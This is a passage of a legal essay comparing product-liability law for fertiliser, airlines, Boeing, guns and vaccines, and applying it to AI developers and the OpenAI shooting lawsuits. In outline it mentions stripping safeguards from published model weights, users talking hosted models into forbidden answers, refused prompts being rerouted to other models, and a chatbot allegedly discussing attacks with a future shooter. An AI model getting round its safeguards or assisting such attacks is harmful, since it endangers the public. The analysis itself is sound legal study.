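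The airlines cited the fertiliser decisions, but Hellerstein distinguished them because fertiliser manufacturers cannot control who buys their product and alters it. He wrote that making them prevent misuse would therefore be an undue burden.

The Port Authority, which had sued the fertiliser makers, was now a defendant as owner of the World Trade Center. Victims said that poor fireproofing and evacuation plans had trapped people who could have escaped. The Port Authority replied that the terrorists' crime broke the chain of causation, an argument much like the one the fertiliser makers had used successfully against it. Hellerstein refused to accept the Port Authority's argument at such an early stage. A landlord has to prepare for serious fires even if a criminal starts them, and the victims could point to the 1993 bombing, which the fertiliser makers could not have foreseen, as a sign that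 terrorists might attack the towers again.

Hellerstein later limited the airlines' duty. American Airlines owed nothing for damage from the second hijacking, of a United plane, as FindLaw's *The District Court Decision in the Remaining 9/11 Litigation* explains. In 2012 he ruled that United owed no duty over a third building, 7 World Trade Center, which collapsed after being struck by debris from the tower that American's plane had hit. A note by the law firm Steptoe, *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7*, quotes him relying on the old principle that a duty extends only as far as the risk a careful person would have perceived.

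### Boeing's cockpit doors

The claims against Boeing were for deaths and injuries caused when two of its 757s crashed, one into the Pentagon and the other into a field in Pennsylvania. The plaintiffs alleged that the hijackers could take over the aircraft because the cockpit doors were too weak. Hellerstein dismissed a strict liability claim over the Pentagon crash, since Virginia does not allow such claims against manufacturers, but let the claims for negligent design and breach of warranty continue. Pennsylvania law also allowed strict liability claims.

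Boeing argued that cockpit doors were not meant to stop an attack. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had stated in 2002 that the doors had served mainly to give pilots privacy and that its rules had not required them to withstand brute force. Hellerstein was unimpressed by this statement, which the agency had issued after the attacks. Federal standards could be evidence of reasonable care, but they did not define a manufacturer's whole duty.

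Boeing also argued that hijackers were not the intended users of the doors, so their ability to break through could not make the doors defective. Hellerstein replied that, on this reasoning, no maker of doors and locks could ever be liable for a break-in. The intended users were the pilots who wanted the door to stay shut and the passengers whose lives depended on it. A plaintiff who claimed that an AI model's safeguards were defective could give the same answer, because a safeguard exists for the people it protects.

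Virginia's courts had been cautious about liability for other people's acts. They had excused a railway after a six-year-old boy threw a switch and derailed a train, partly because nobody had tampered with that switch before. Hellerstein pointed out that terrorists, by contrast, had often hijacked aircraft. He also distinguished an earlier case about a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, allegedly because of a faulty navigation system. The court in that case had found Boeing not liable because the company could not have foreseen that Soviet fighters would shoot down a lost passenger plane.

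Whether the doors were defective was a matter for trial. Under Pennsylvania law, the court would weigh the danger against the feasibility of a safer door, its cost and any new problems it might cause. Stronger doors were clearly feasible, since US airlines had fitted them across their fleets by April 2003. But they could also do harm. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used a reinforced door to lock his captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

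The defendants sought to appeal against the 2003 ruling. Shannon, reporting for FlightGlobal, quotes Boeing's position that "the issue at hand is terrorism not negligence". The remaining death and injury cases settled, the last in 2011, and no jury ever decided whether the airlines or Boeing had been careless.

### The insurance cap and the Victim Compensation Fund

Eleven days after the attacks, with airlines losing money quickly and insurers withdrawing cover for terrorism, Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited their liability for the attacks to their existing insurance, and soon extended that protection to aircraft manufacturers, airports and those with a property interest in the World Trade Center.

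The airlines had roughly $1.5 billion of liability cover for each plane. The two crashes at the World Trade Center killed about 2,750 people, so the combined $3 billion would have come to about $1.1 million per death, with nothing left for the injured or the destroyed buildings.

The same law created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which paid people who gave up their right to sue the companies. They did not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but they had to accept limits on their awards, including $250,000 for pain and suffering and no punitive damages. Hellerstein described the limits as likely to produce smaller awards than a successful lawsuit. The fund's administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, based the rest of each award largely on the victim's lost earnings, so the families of highly paid people generally received more.

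By the end of its first phase in 2004, the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund had paid about $7 billion for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries. The average award for a death was about $2.1 million, nearly twice the insurance available per death at the World Trade Center. About 97% of eligible families took part. Congress reopened the fund in 2011, mainly for people who had fallen ill after exposure to dust from the attacks, and in 2019 it extended the deadline for claims to 2090.

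Taxpayers paid for the whole fund and the airlines contributed nothing, whereas reactor owners contribute after a nuclear accident. Congress designed the fund after the attacks, when the victims were already known and public sympathy was at its height. The victims of the two fertiliser bombs had no comparable fund. A similar fund after an AI catastrophe would depend on a future Congress being equally generous.

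### The SAFETY Act

Companies that made scanners, barriers and other defences worried that they could be sued if their products failed to stop an attack. Congress responded with the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002 (the SAFETY Act). A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines the technology and decides how much liability insurance the company must carry. If an attack follows, the company's liability is capped at that amount, and victims cannot obtain punitive damages. The department interprets the Act to mean that victims can sue the seller but not its suppliers or customers.

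A company can apply for a further approval, called certification, which the department grants if it finds that the product works as intended and is safe. Courts then presume that the company has a complete defence. Victims can overcome this presumption only by showing that the company committed fraud or wilful misconduct in the information it gave the department, so proof of carelessness is not enough.

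The Act applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism. In 2017, a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas music festival. MGM Resorts owned both the festival site and the hotel he fired from, and its security contractor had certification under the Act. In 2018, MGM asked federal courts to declare that the Act protected it from the victims' claims, although the Secretary had made no such determination. MGM settled the following year for up to $800 million, so the courts never ruled on the argument.

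Software can qualify for the Act's protection, and a program that detects weapons in X-ray images of luggage would be a likely candidate. A general-purpose AI model probably would not qualify, because the Act covers technology whose specific purpose is to prevent terrorism or limit its harm. In exchange for protection, the government can examine the product and require insurance before any harm occurs.

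### Why the courts answered differently

Four considerations account for most of the difference between the rulings.

| | Fertiliser makers | Airlines | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control at the time of the crime | None after the sale | Decided who and what came aboard | None after delivery |
| Known attempts | Earlier bombings, which judges thought too few or remote | Many hijackings | Many hijackings |
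| Safer alternative | An additive, allegedly at nominal cost | Better screening | A stronger door |
| Alteration by the criminal | Turned fertiliser into an explosive | None | None |
| Outcome | Claims dismissed | Claims allowed to proceed | Most claims allowed to proceed |

Hellerstein gave great weight to control when he compared the airlines with the fertiliser makers, but control cannot explain his decision about Boeing, which had delivered its aircraft years earlier. Boeing differed from the fertiliser makers because the criminals used its product unaltered, and because the part in question was the barrier between them and the controls.

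The Port Authority lost its case even though it alleged that an additive would have made the fertiliser safer at almost no cost, because judges do not compare the costs of designs until they have decided that the manufacturer owed a duty.

### The same factors applied to AI models

A developer that runs a model on its own computers is in much the same position as an airline at the boarding gate, because every request passes through its systems and it can refuse the request or close the account. The comparison is imperfect because a gun in a bag is easier to recognise than a dangerous question, which may come from a student. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, has no more control over a later attack than ICI had over a bag of fertiliser in Kansas, but it gave up that control by choosing to publish. If courts treated lack of control as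 a complete defence, developers could escape liability by choosing the form of release that is harder to correct, and the Boeing ruling gives courts a reason not to treat it that way.

Past attempts at misuse will probably count against AI developers more than they did against the fertiliser makers. Much depends on how broadly a judge describes the danger. The Third Circuit asked whether the makers could have foreseen an incident like the World Trade Center bombing, while Hellerstein asked whether a hijacked plane might crash somewhere. Had the Third Circuit asked whether some criminal would eventually make a bomb from fertiliser, it would have been much more likely to say yes. Developers that set capability thresholds for biological weapons have already described the misuse in broad terms, and Anthropic has published accounts of attempts it blocked. If a developer publishes its model's weights,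 what it knew on the day of release would matter most, since it can do little afterwards. A developer that hosts its model keeps learning about new attempts and can act on them, so a court could expect more of it over time.

Safer designs also differ between models kept on the developer's servers and models people can download. On its own servers, a developer can add a filter that checks requests and answers, and improve it when someone gets around it. The filter uses computing power and wrongly refuses some requests from legitimate researchers. Someone who downloads the weights can switch off such a filter or train the model to ignore its safeguards, so the developer would have to build safety into the weights, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. That might make the model less useful to biologists. A plaintiff could argue that the safer alternative was to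 keep the model on the developer's servers. The developer would reply that this is a different product, because people download models to study them, adapt them and keep their own data private.

For a developer that publishes its model's weights, the best defence is probably that someone else altered the product, but the strength of that defence varies by state. New York's highest court has held that a manufacturer is not liable when someone removes a machine's safety guard, even if the removal was foreseeable. A New York court might treat a model whose safeguards have been trained away the same way. New Jersey's courts can hold a manufacturer responsible for an alteration that its industry could reasonably have anticipated, and AI developers know that people remove safeguards from published models. A user who talks a hosted model into giving a forbidden answer has not altered the model,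 and is more like someone who gets past an airport screener.

Even a developer that hosts its model could argue that the model's answers were only a raw material, since the attacker still had to do the rest of the work, as the fertiliser bombers did. That argument would be weaker if the chatbot had supplied a complete plan, and it would hardly apply to an AI agent that carried out a cyberattack itself.

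Hellerstein's later rulings could help a developer whose safeguards worked. In one case Anthropic reported, Claude refused prompts and an intermediary platform then sent them to other companies' models. If one of those models had helped someone carry out an attack, Anthropic could have argued that it was no more responsible than American Airlines was for the hijacking of United's plane.

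## Firearms and vaccines: makers protected by statute

Congress limited the airlines' liability for the 11 September attacks after they happened, but its protection for makers of firearms and vaccines is in place before any injury occurs. It protected gun makers because it thought they should not pay for other people's crimes, and vaccine makers because it feared they would stop making vaccines. In exchange, Congress set up a compensation fund for people injured by vaccines, but it did not do the same for shooting victims.

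### The lawsuits behind the firearms act

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun shops and four distributors. It accused them of creating a public nuisance, a wrong against a whole community, by adding to the costs of the city's police, fire department and public hospital. Plaintiffs from 30 states eventually sued the industry. The industry's supporters in Congress warned that a single successful case could destroy it. Their opponents answered that only 57 of some 10 million tort suits between 1993 and 2003 had involved gun companies.

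Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in October 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), the Act generally bars suits against gun manufacturers, distributors, importers and dealers when someone else uses their product to commit a crime. The bar applies in state and federal courts, whether the plaintiff is a city or an individual and whether the suit seeks damages, fines or a court order. The Act also required courts to dismiss pending suits of this kind.

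Earlier versions of the bill would have let victims sue over a company's recklessness or gross negligence, but Congress left that provision out of the final law. A plaintiff who can prove that a gun maker was reckless or grossly negligent must therefore still show that the case fits one of the law's exceptions.

### The six exceptions

The text of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), still allows:

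1. suits by direct victims against someone convicted of supplying a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug crime;
2. suits against a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows or should know is likely to misuse it, or for negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as carelessness in itself;
3. suits against a maker or seller that knowingly broke a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing of the product", if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm;
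4. suits for breach of a contract or warranty connected with the purchase;
5. suits over injuries that result directly from a defect in design or manufacture, when someone uses the gun as intended or in a foreseeable way;
6. actions by the Attorney General to enforce federal gun laws.

Several of the Act's exceptions are narrower than they look. The exception for negligent entrustment rarely reaches manufacturers because it applies to sellers, which the Act defines as importers, dealers and sellers of ammunition. The warranty exception, however, has helped some people other than buyers. Everytown Law's *VIII. Other Exceptions*, part of a gun-control group's litigation guide, cites a Texas case in which a federal court applied it to protesters whom police had injured with rubber bullets.

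The exception for defects does not apply if a deliberate act that was also a crime caused the gun to fire, because the law treats that act as the sole proximate cause of the injury. Congress thereby settled in advance the question that judges had to work out in the Oklahoma City and September 11 cases. The rule can cover accidents. In 2009 the Illinois Supreme Court applied it after a 13-year-old took the magazine out of his father's pistol, thought the gun was empty and shot and killed a friend. A juvenile court had found that he committed involuntary manslaughter, so the friend's parents could not sue Beretta for failing to fit a device that stops a pistol from firing without its magazine.

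### Soto v. Bushmaster

Lawyers call the exception for violating a statute the predicate exception, and courts disagree about which statutes qualify. The Congressional Research Service recounts that New York City relied on a state law against criminal nuisance, which a federal appeals court held was too general. The court added that a statute can qualify without mentioning guns if courts have applied it to gun sales or if it clearly concerns such sales. Another federal court held that California's nuisance law did not qualify, but an Indiana court accepted Indiana's.

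The best-known case followed the December 2012 attack on Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, in which a gunman with a Bushmaster rifle killed 20 children and six adults. Families of nine of the dead sued the companies that made, distributed and sold the rifle. They argued mainly that selling a military-style weapon to civilians was negligent entrustment. In March 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected that theory but, by four votes to three, allowed a narrower claim about advertising.

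This claim relied on a state law against unfair trade practices. The families said that the companies had promoted the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings", and that the gunman, who had dreamed as a child of joining the army, chose it for its military image. The court read "applicable" to mean capable of being applied, and noted that courts had already applied the law to gun sales. It added that consumer protection law was the traditional way to regulate how companies advertise dangerous products. But on this reading, plaintiffs could use many general statutes to avoid the immunity.

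The families still had to prove that the advertising helped cause the massacre, which the court warned might be a "Herculean task", but the case settled before they had to do so. Remington, the rifle's manufacturer, had gone bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020, and its insurers agreed in February 2022 to pay $73 million, or about $8.1 million per family. Insurance mattered as much as the legal ruling, because the families might not have been able to collect a verdict from Remington alone.

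After the ruling, California and New Jersey passed laws that impose duties on the gun industry. Plaintiffs can try to cite these laws as the statute a company violated. Some members of Congress want to stop such suits. The *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act*, a 2026 discussion draft from Senator Curtis's office, would rewrite the existing Act's definitions and again require courts to dismiss pending cases that the immunity covers.

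### Knowledge and participation

A company can also lose its immunity by aiding and abetting an illegal gun sale. The leading decision on what counts as aiding and abetting concerned social media. On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a 2016 law that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their sites to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms recommended its videos.

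In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Court accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its operations, but it required conscious and culpable participation in the attack itself. Under this test, stronger proof of knowledge can make up for weaker proof of assistance, and vice versa. The family had weak evidence of both. The companies had treated ISIS much like any other user, and nobody alleged that the gunman had planned the attack on their sites. The Court found no duty to remove users, and held that failing to remove them can count as assistance only with very strong proof of knowledge and help.

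The Court contrasted this with *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a woman who had kept the accounts for her partner's burglary business. She was liable when he killed a man during a burglary, although she had not known of that crime. Her involvement was so regular and deliberate that she could be held liable for the foreseeable results of the whole enterprise.

In June 2025 the Court applied the same principles to guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers for the drug cartels. An appeal court had let the suit continue, comparing the gun makers to a drug company that sold a doctor suspiciously large quantities of its drugs and encouraged him with discounts.

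The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the drug company had helped a known customer, whereas Mexico had not identified a single criminal sale that the manufacturers assisted. Most manufacturers sold to distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico's complaint said that they supplied honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms. Their failure to police dealers better was indifference rather than assistance. Military-style rifles and models with Spanish names also appealed to law-abiding buyers. Knowing that some customers will commit crimes is therefore not enough. The plaintiff must link the company to particular crimes or show that its help for criminals was pervasive and deliberate.

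A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), objects that the same conduct can easily be described as either acting or failing to act. A driver who hits a pedestrian has failed to brake, but nobody would call that inaction. A company that has supplied a dubious dealer for years can likewise describe the next delivery as doing nothing new. The criticism of how the Court treated routine sales is good, but it does not answer the objection that Mexico's claims were too vague.

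An AI developer that serves millions of people on the same terms could defend itself in a similar way. The defence would weaken if its staff learned what a particular user was planning and kept serving him. A chatbot also writes its own answers, whereas the social media companies mostly carried other people's words. But many plaintiffs would not need to prove aiding and abetting, because developers have no general immunity from ordinary negligence claims, which require neither knowledge of the crime nor participation in it. Mexico had to rely on aiding and abetting because the firearms act had taken away the negligence claim.

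### Why vaccine makers received protection

In the early 1980s, parents began to blame the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for seizures and brain damage. Plaintiffs filed nine suits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, there were shortages. Later studies found little evidence that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage, so fear of liability had endangered the supply of a vaccine that was probably much safer than the plaintiffs claimed.

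Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program to pay for injuries regardless of fault. The money comes from a 75-cent tax on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a dose of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25. Claimants file against the government in a special federal court. If they suffered an injury on an official list within the listed time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For other injuries, claimants must prove causation.

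Awards cover medical care and lost earnings, but no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering, a limit Congress has not raised since 1986. Claimants may reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court made that option much less useful in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a dose in 1992. The programme refused her compensation, so her parents sued the company that had taken over Lederle, arguing that it should have sold a safer design.

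The Act bars liability for side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly made and came with proper warnings. The Court ruled six to two that this bars every claim about a vaccine's design. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the law takes the design as given because it mentions only manufacture and warnings. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design was available, and that the Court had left nobody responsible for making companies improve their vaccines.

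### Emergency immunity and the two compensation programmes

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act), which Congress passed two months after the firearms act, goes further. Once the health secretary declares an emergency, those who make, distribute or administer the vaccines, drugs, tests and devices that the declaration covers are immune from almost every claim for losses these products cause. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which plaintiffs must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The declaration for Covid-19 runs until the end of 2029.

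People injured by these products can apply to a separate Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which is much less generous.

| | Vaccine Injury Compensation Program | Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Routine childhood vaccines, including seasonal flu | Products under an emergency declaration, including Covid-19 vaccines |
| Deadline for injuries | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
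| Decision-maker | A federal court | Health department officials, with no appeal to a court |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyers' fees | Paid, often even if the claim fails | Not paid |
| Share of decided claims found eligible | About 48% by 2025 | About 3% by mid-2024 |

By 2025 the older programme had accepted roughly 12,000 of 25,000 decided claims and paid about $5.5 billion. More than 5,000 of the rejected claims blamed vaccines for autism, a link the court found no good evidence for. Excluding those claims, about 60% succeeded. Most successful claims end in settlements, so payment does not necessarily mean the vaccine caused the injury.

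The Government Accountability Office reported that by June 2024 the emergency programme had received about 13,000 claims, decided a quarter of them and found 92 eligible. By late 2025 it had paid only about 40 of some 14,000 claims over Covid-19 products. Many claims were late or lacked medical records, so the low number of payments does not prove that officials wrongly rejected deserving people. But the programme's one-year deadline and lack of funding for lawyers make late or incomplete claims more likely.

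Politicians have attacked both schemes. In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the older programme broken and promised to fix it. Members of Congress introduced bills that year to repeal each form of immunity. Covid-19 vaccines cannot move to the older programme unless Congress first taxes them.

### Benefits to others and incentives for care

Vaccines also protect people who did not pay for them, which is the best economic argument for shielding their makers. Suppose a dose sells for $20, costs $15 to make, causes an average of $10 in injuries and prevents $100 of illness among people other than the buyer. A maker that must pay for the injuries loses an average of $5 per dose and stops production, although the vaccine does far more good than harm. Ramakrishnan has a similar worry about strict liability for AI.

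Immunity solves this problem but weakens the incentive for care. If a purer vaccine cost $2 more per dose and halved the injuries, a liable maker would gain $3 per dose by switching, while an immune maker would lose $2. The tax that supports the older fund does not restore the incentive, because a company with a safer vaccine pays the same 75 cents. A subsidy could keep the vaccine on the market without removing the incentive.

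Regulators can do some of what the lawsuits would have done. A vaccine maker must normally show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and officials monitor for injuries afterwards. In 1999 that monitoring linked a new rotavirus vaccine to bowel obstructions, and the manufacturer withdrew it about a year after approval. Japan adopted a purer whooping cough vaccine in 1981, but American infants did not routinely receive one until the 1990s. That delay spanned years of heavy litigation as well as the first years of immunity, so it is not strong evidence for or against immunity.

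The argument that a product also benefits people who don't buy it is weaker for guns. Some supporters say that armed citizens deter criminals, which protects their neighbours, but guns also injure people who never bought one. Congress instead justified protecting gun makers by citing the right to bear arms and fairness to companies whose products work as intended. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the 2005 Act increased the production and sale of handguns but had little effect on long guns. This suggests that liability had been limiting supply, but it doesn't show that manufacturers became less careful. No federal agency has to approve an ordinary American-made gun before sale, and Congress has barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating guns, so little replaces the lawsuits that the Act blocks.

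Vaccine makers' legal immunity comes with two substitutes for liability, approval before release and a fund for victims. A law protecting AI developers could include either one. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would protect developers that publish safety reports, includes neither. Outsiders can learn from a published report what the company has tested, but publication doesn't give a regulator the power to block a release, as the FDA can block the sale of a vaccine.

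A fund modelled on the vaccine programme would not be enough for an AI catastrophe. The vaccine fund works because serious injuries are rare and happen separately, and it pays out roughly $200 million a year. Damages of $200 billion from a single AI disaster would equal a thousand years of those payments. Covering such losses would require something closer to nuclear reactor owners' promise to pay after an accident, and probably a government guarantee as well.

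## The lawsuits against OpenAI over two mass shootings

Congress has not given AI developers the kind of protection it gave the makers of guns and vaccines, so the victims of an attacker who used a chatbot can sue the chatbot's developer under ordinary law. Survivors and bereaved families have sued OpenAI after two mass shootings, one in Canada and one in Florida. These appear to be the first lawsuits seeking damages from an AI developer over a mass shooting. As of early December 2026, courts had not yet ruled on OpenAI's requests to dismiss them, and most of the plaintiffs' allegations about the company were unproven.

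### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school before taking her own life. Another 27 people were injured, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

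OpenAI acknowledges that it closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack, for breaking its rules on violent content. It considered telling the police but decided against it. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says the messages did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooting. In April, chief executive Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". His apology does not concede that the law required OpenAI to do so.

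The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs also say that the company's leaders vetoed the recommendation to protect its reputation, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says Lehane had no part in the decision. He also told NPR that public relations played no role (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

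The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first suit on 9 March, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Victims and their families filed seven suits in San Francisco in late April, and teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province and the local school district have since sued, and by November there were 41 cases.

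OpenAI wants Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to send all the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits to British Columbia, much as Union Carbide wanted the Bhopal cases sent to India. It argues that the police officers, mental-health workers and school officials who could explain what caused the attack are in British Columbia, where a Californian subpoena can't reach them, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The families answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also fear that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules would leave some of them with little more than funeral costs. The foreign government prefers the American court, as India's did after Bhopal. Corley plans to hear the motion on 17 December. If she keeps the cases, she might still apply Canadian law to some questions, such as damages.

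On 3 December Corley refused to keep most of the chat records secret. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, privacy in British Columbia and the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts when communications companies may disclose their customers' messages. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered public versions of the complaints by 8 December, omitting weapon-making instructions and some names.

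### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed Tiru Chabba, a visiting manager from a catering company, and Robert Morales, who worked for the university's dining service. He wounded five others. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, with murder, and the court scheduled his trial for October 2026.

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026. EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026), a republished *Tallahassee Democrat* story, describes her 76-page complaint. She alleges that ChatGPT formed something like a friendship with Ikner, a lonely man, talked with him for months about subjects including mass shootings, and answered practical questions shortly before the attack. Her lawyers argue that any thinking person who had followed those conversations would have realised he was planning to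 hurt people. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. The company says it identified the account after the attack and contacted the police.

Reese Gourley, a student who survived being shot, sued OpenAI in August for compensatory and punitive damages (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In response to one of the Florida suits, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

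Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over this shooting and other crimes. To convict a company of helping to commit murder, prosecutors would normally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone acting for it intended to help the killer. Joshi has to prove only that OpenAI was more likely than not careless.

The two sets of cases differ most in what OpenAI's staff allegedly knew. Employees had read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages before she killed anyone, whereas Joshi's case depends mainly on what ChatGPT should have been able to detect on its own.

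### Whether a chatbot is a product

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a constantly changing online service and not a fixed, tangible product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). In California, this distinction can determine who has the burden of proof. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, the burden stays with the plaintiff. California and Florida both let injured bystanders bring product claims, so it would not matter that the victims had never used ChatGPT.

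The best-known ruling for the plaintiffs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots, some of which imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review Conway's reasoning.

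Neither Corley nor the judge in Tallahassee has to follow *Garcia*. But in 2023 another judge in Corley's court took a similar approach to claims that social media had harmed children. She considered separately whether each feature resembled part of a tangible product, and allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks.

That approach would favour one of the allegations about Tumbler Ridge. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* describes the suit of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old with catastrophic gunshot wounds. Her lawyers say that an OpenAI help page told people with deactivated accounts how to register again, which made bans easy to evade. A poor system for keeping out banned users is a defect in a feature, regardless of what those users typed.

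Gebala's larger complaint is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to discuss violence with its users at all, and that the chatbot deepened the attacker's fixation. This is harder to place on either side of Conway's line. A judge could reasonably call it a claim about design or about expression, because the design can do harm only through the words it produces. In the ruling on secrecy, Corley described ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems as a central issue in the cases, but she did not decide whether the responses were defective.

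Even if OpenAI wins this argument, it will still face claims of negligence, which apply to services as well as products.

### Section 230

Internet companies usually defend themselves against claims over harmful content with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, so the victim of a defamatory post can rarely sue the social network that carried it.

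ChatGPT writes its own answers, and the Act counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. A developer could reply that its model only recombines other people's writing at a user's request. That argument works better for a search engine that displays an extract from a web page than for a chatbot that composes new sentences. At a 2023 hearing in a case against Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover writing generated by AI, but the Supreme Court did not rule on the point. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the *Garcia* case. OpenAI has raised it against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT.

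Section 230 is even less likely to defeat the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a model sued a networking website whose owners allegedly knew that two men were using it to find women to drug and rape. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because she wanted the owners to warn users about the men, not to remove or edit anything. The court left open whether California law required them to give that warning.

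### Free speech

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. American courts have repeatedly rejected claims that books or entertainment caused violence or injury. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls killed at a Kentucky school sued companies whose games, films and websites the 14-year-old gunman had used. The appeal court held that the companies could not have foreseen his reaction, and that the ideas in a game were not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the court held that a publisher was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its encyclopaedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools and other courts had treated as products.

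People use ChatGPT in both ways. But an encyclopaedia gives every reader the same text, and its writers never learn what any reader intends. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, and may do so after months of messages in which that person has revealed a great deal. A developer can also train its model to answer differently when a user seems dangerous.

Plaintiffs have won a few cases over dangerous speech. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station that ran a contest in which listeners raced to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers chasing him had forced another driver off the road, killing the driver. The court rejected the station's free-speech defence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeal court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. The publisher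 had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals.

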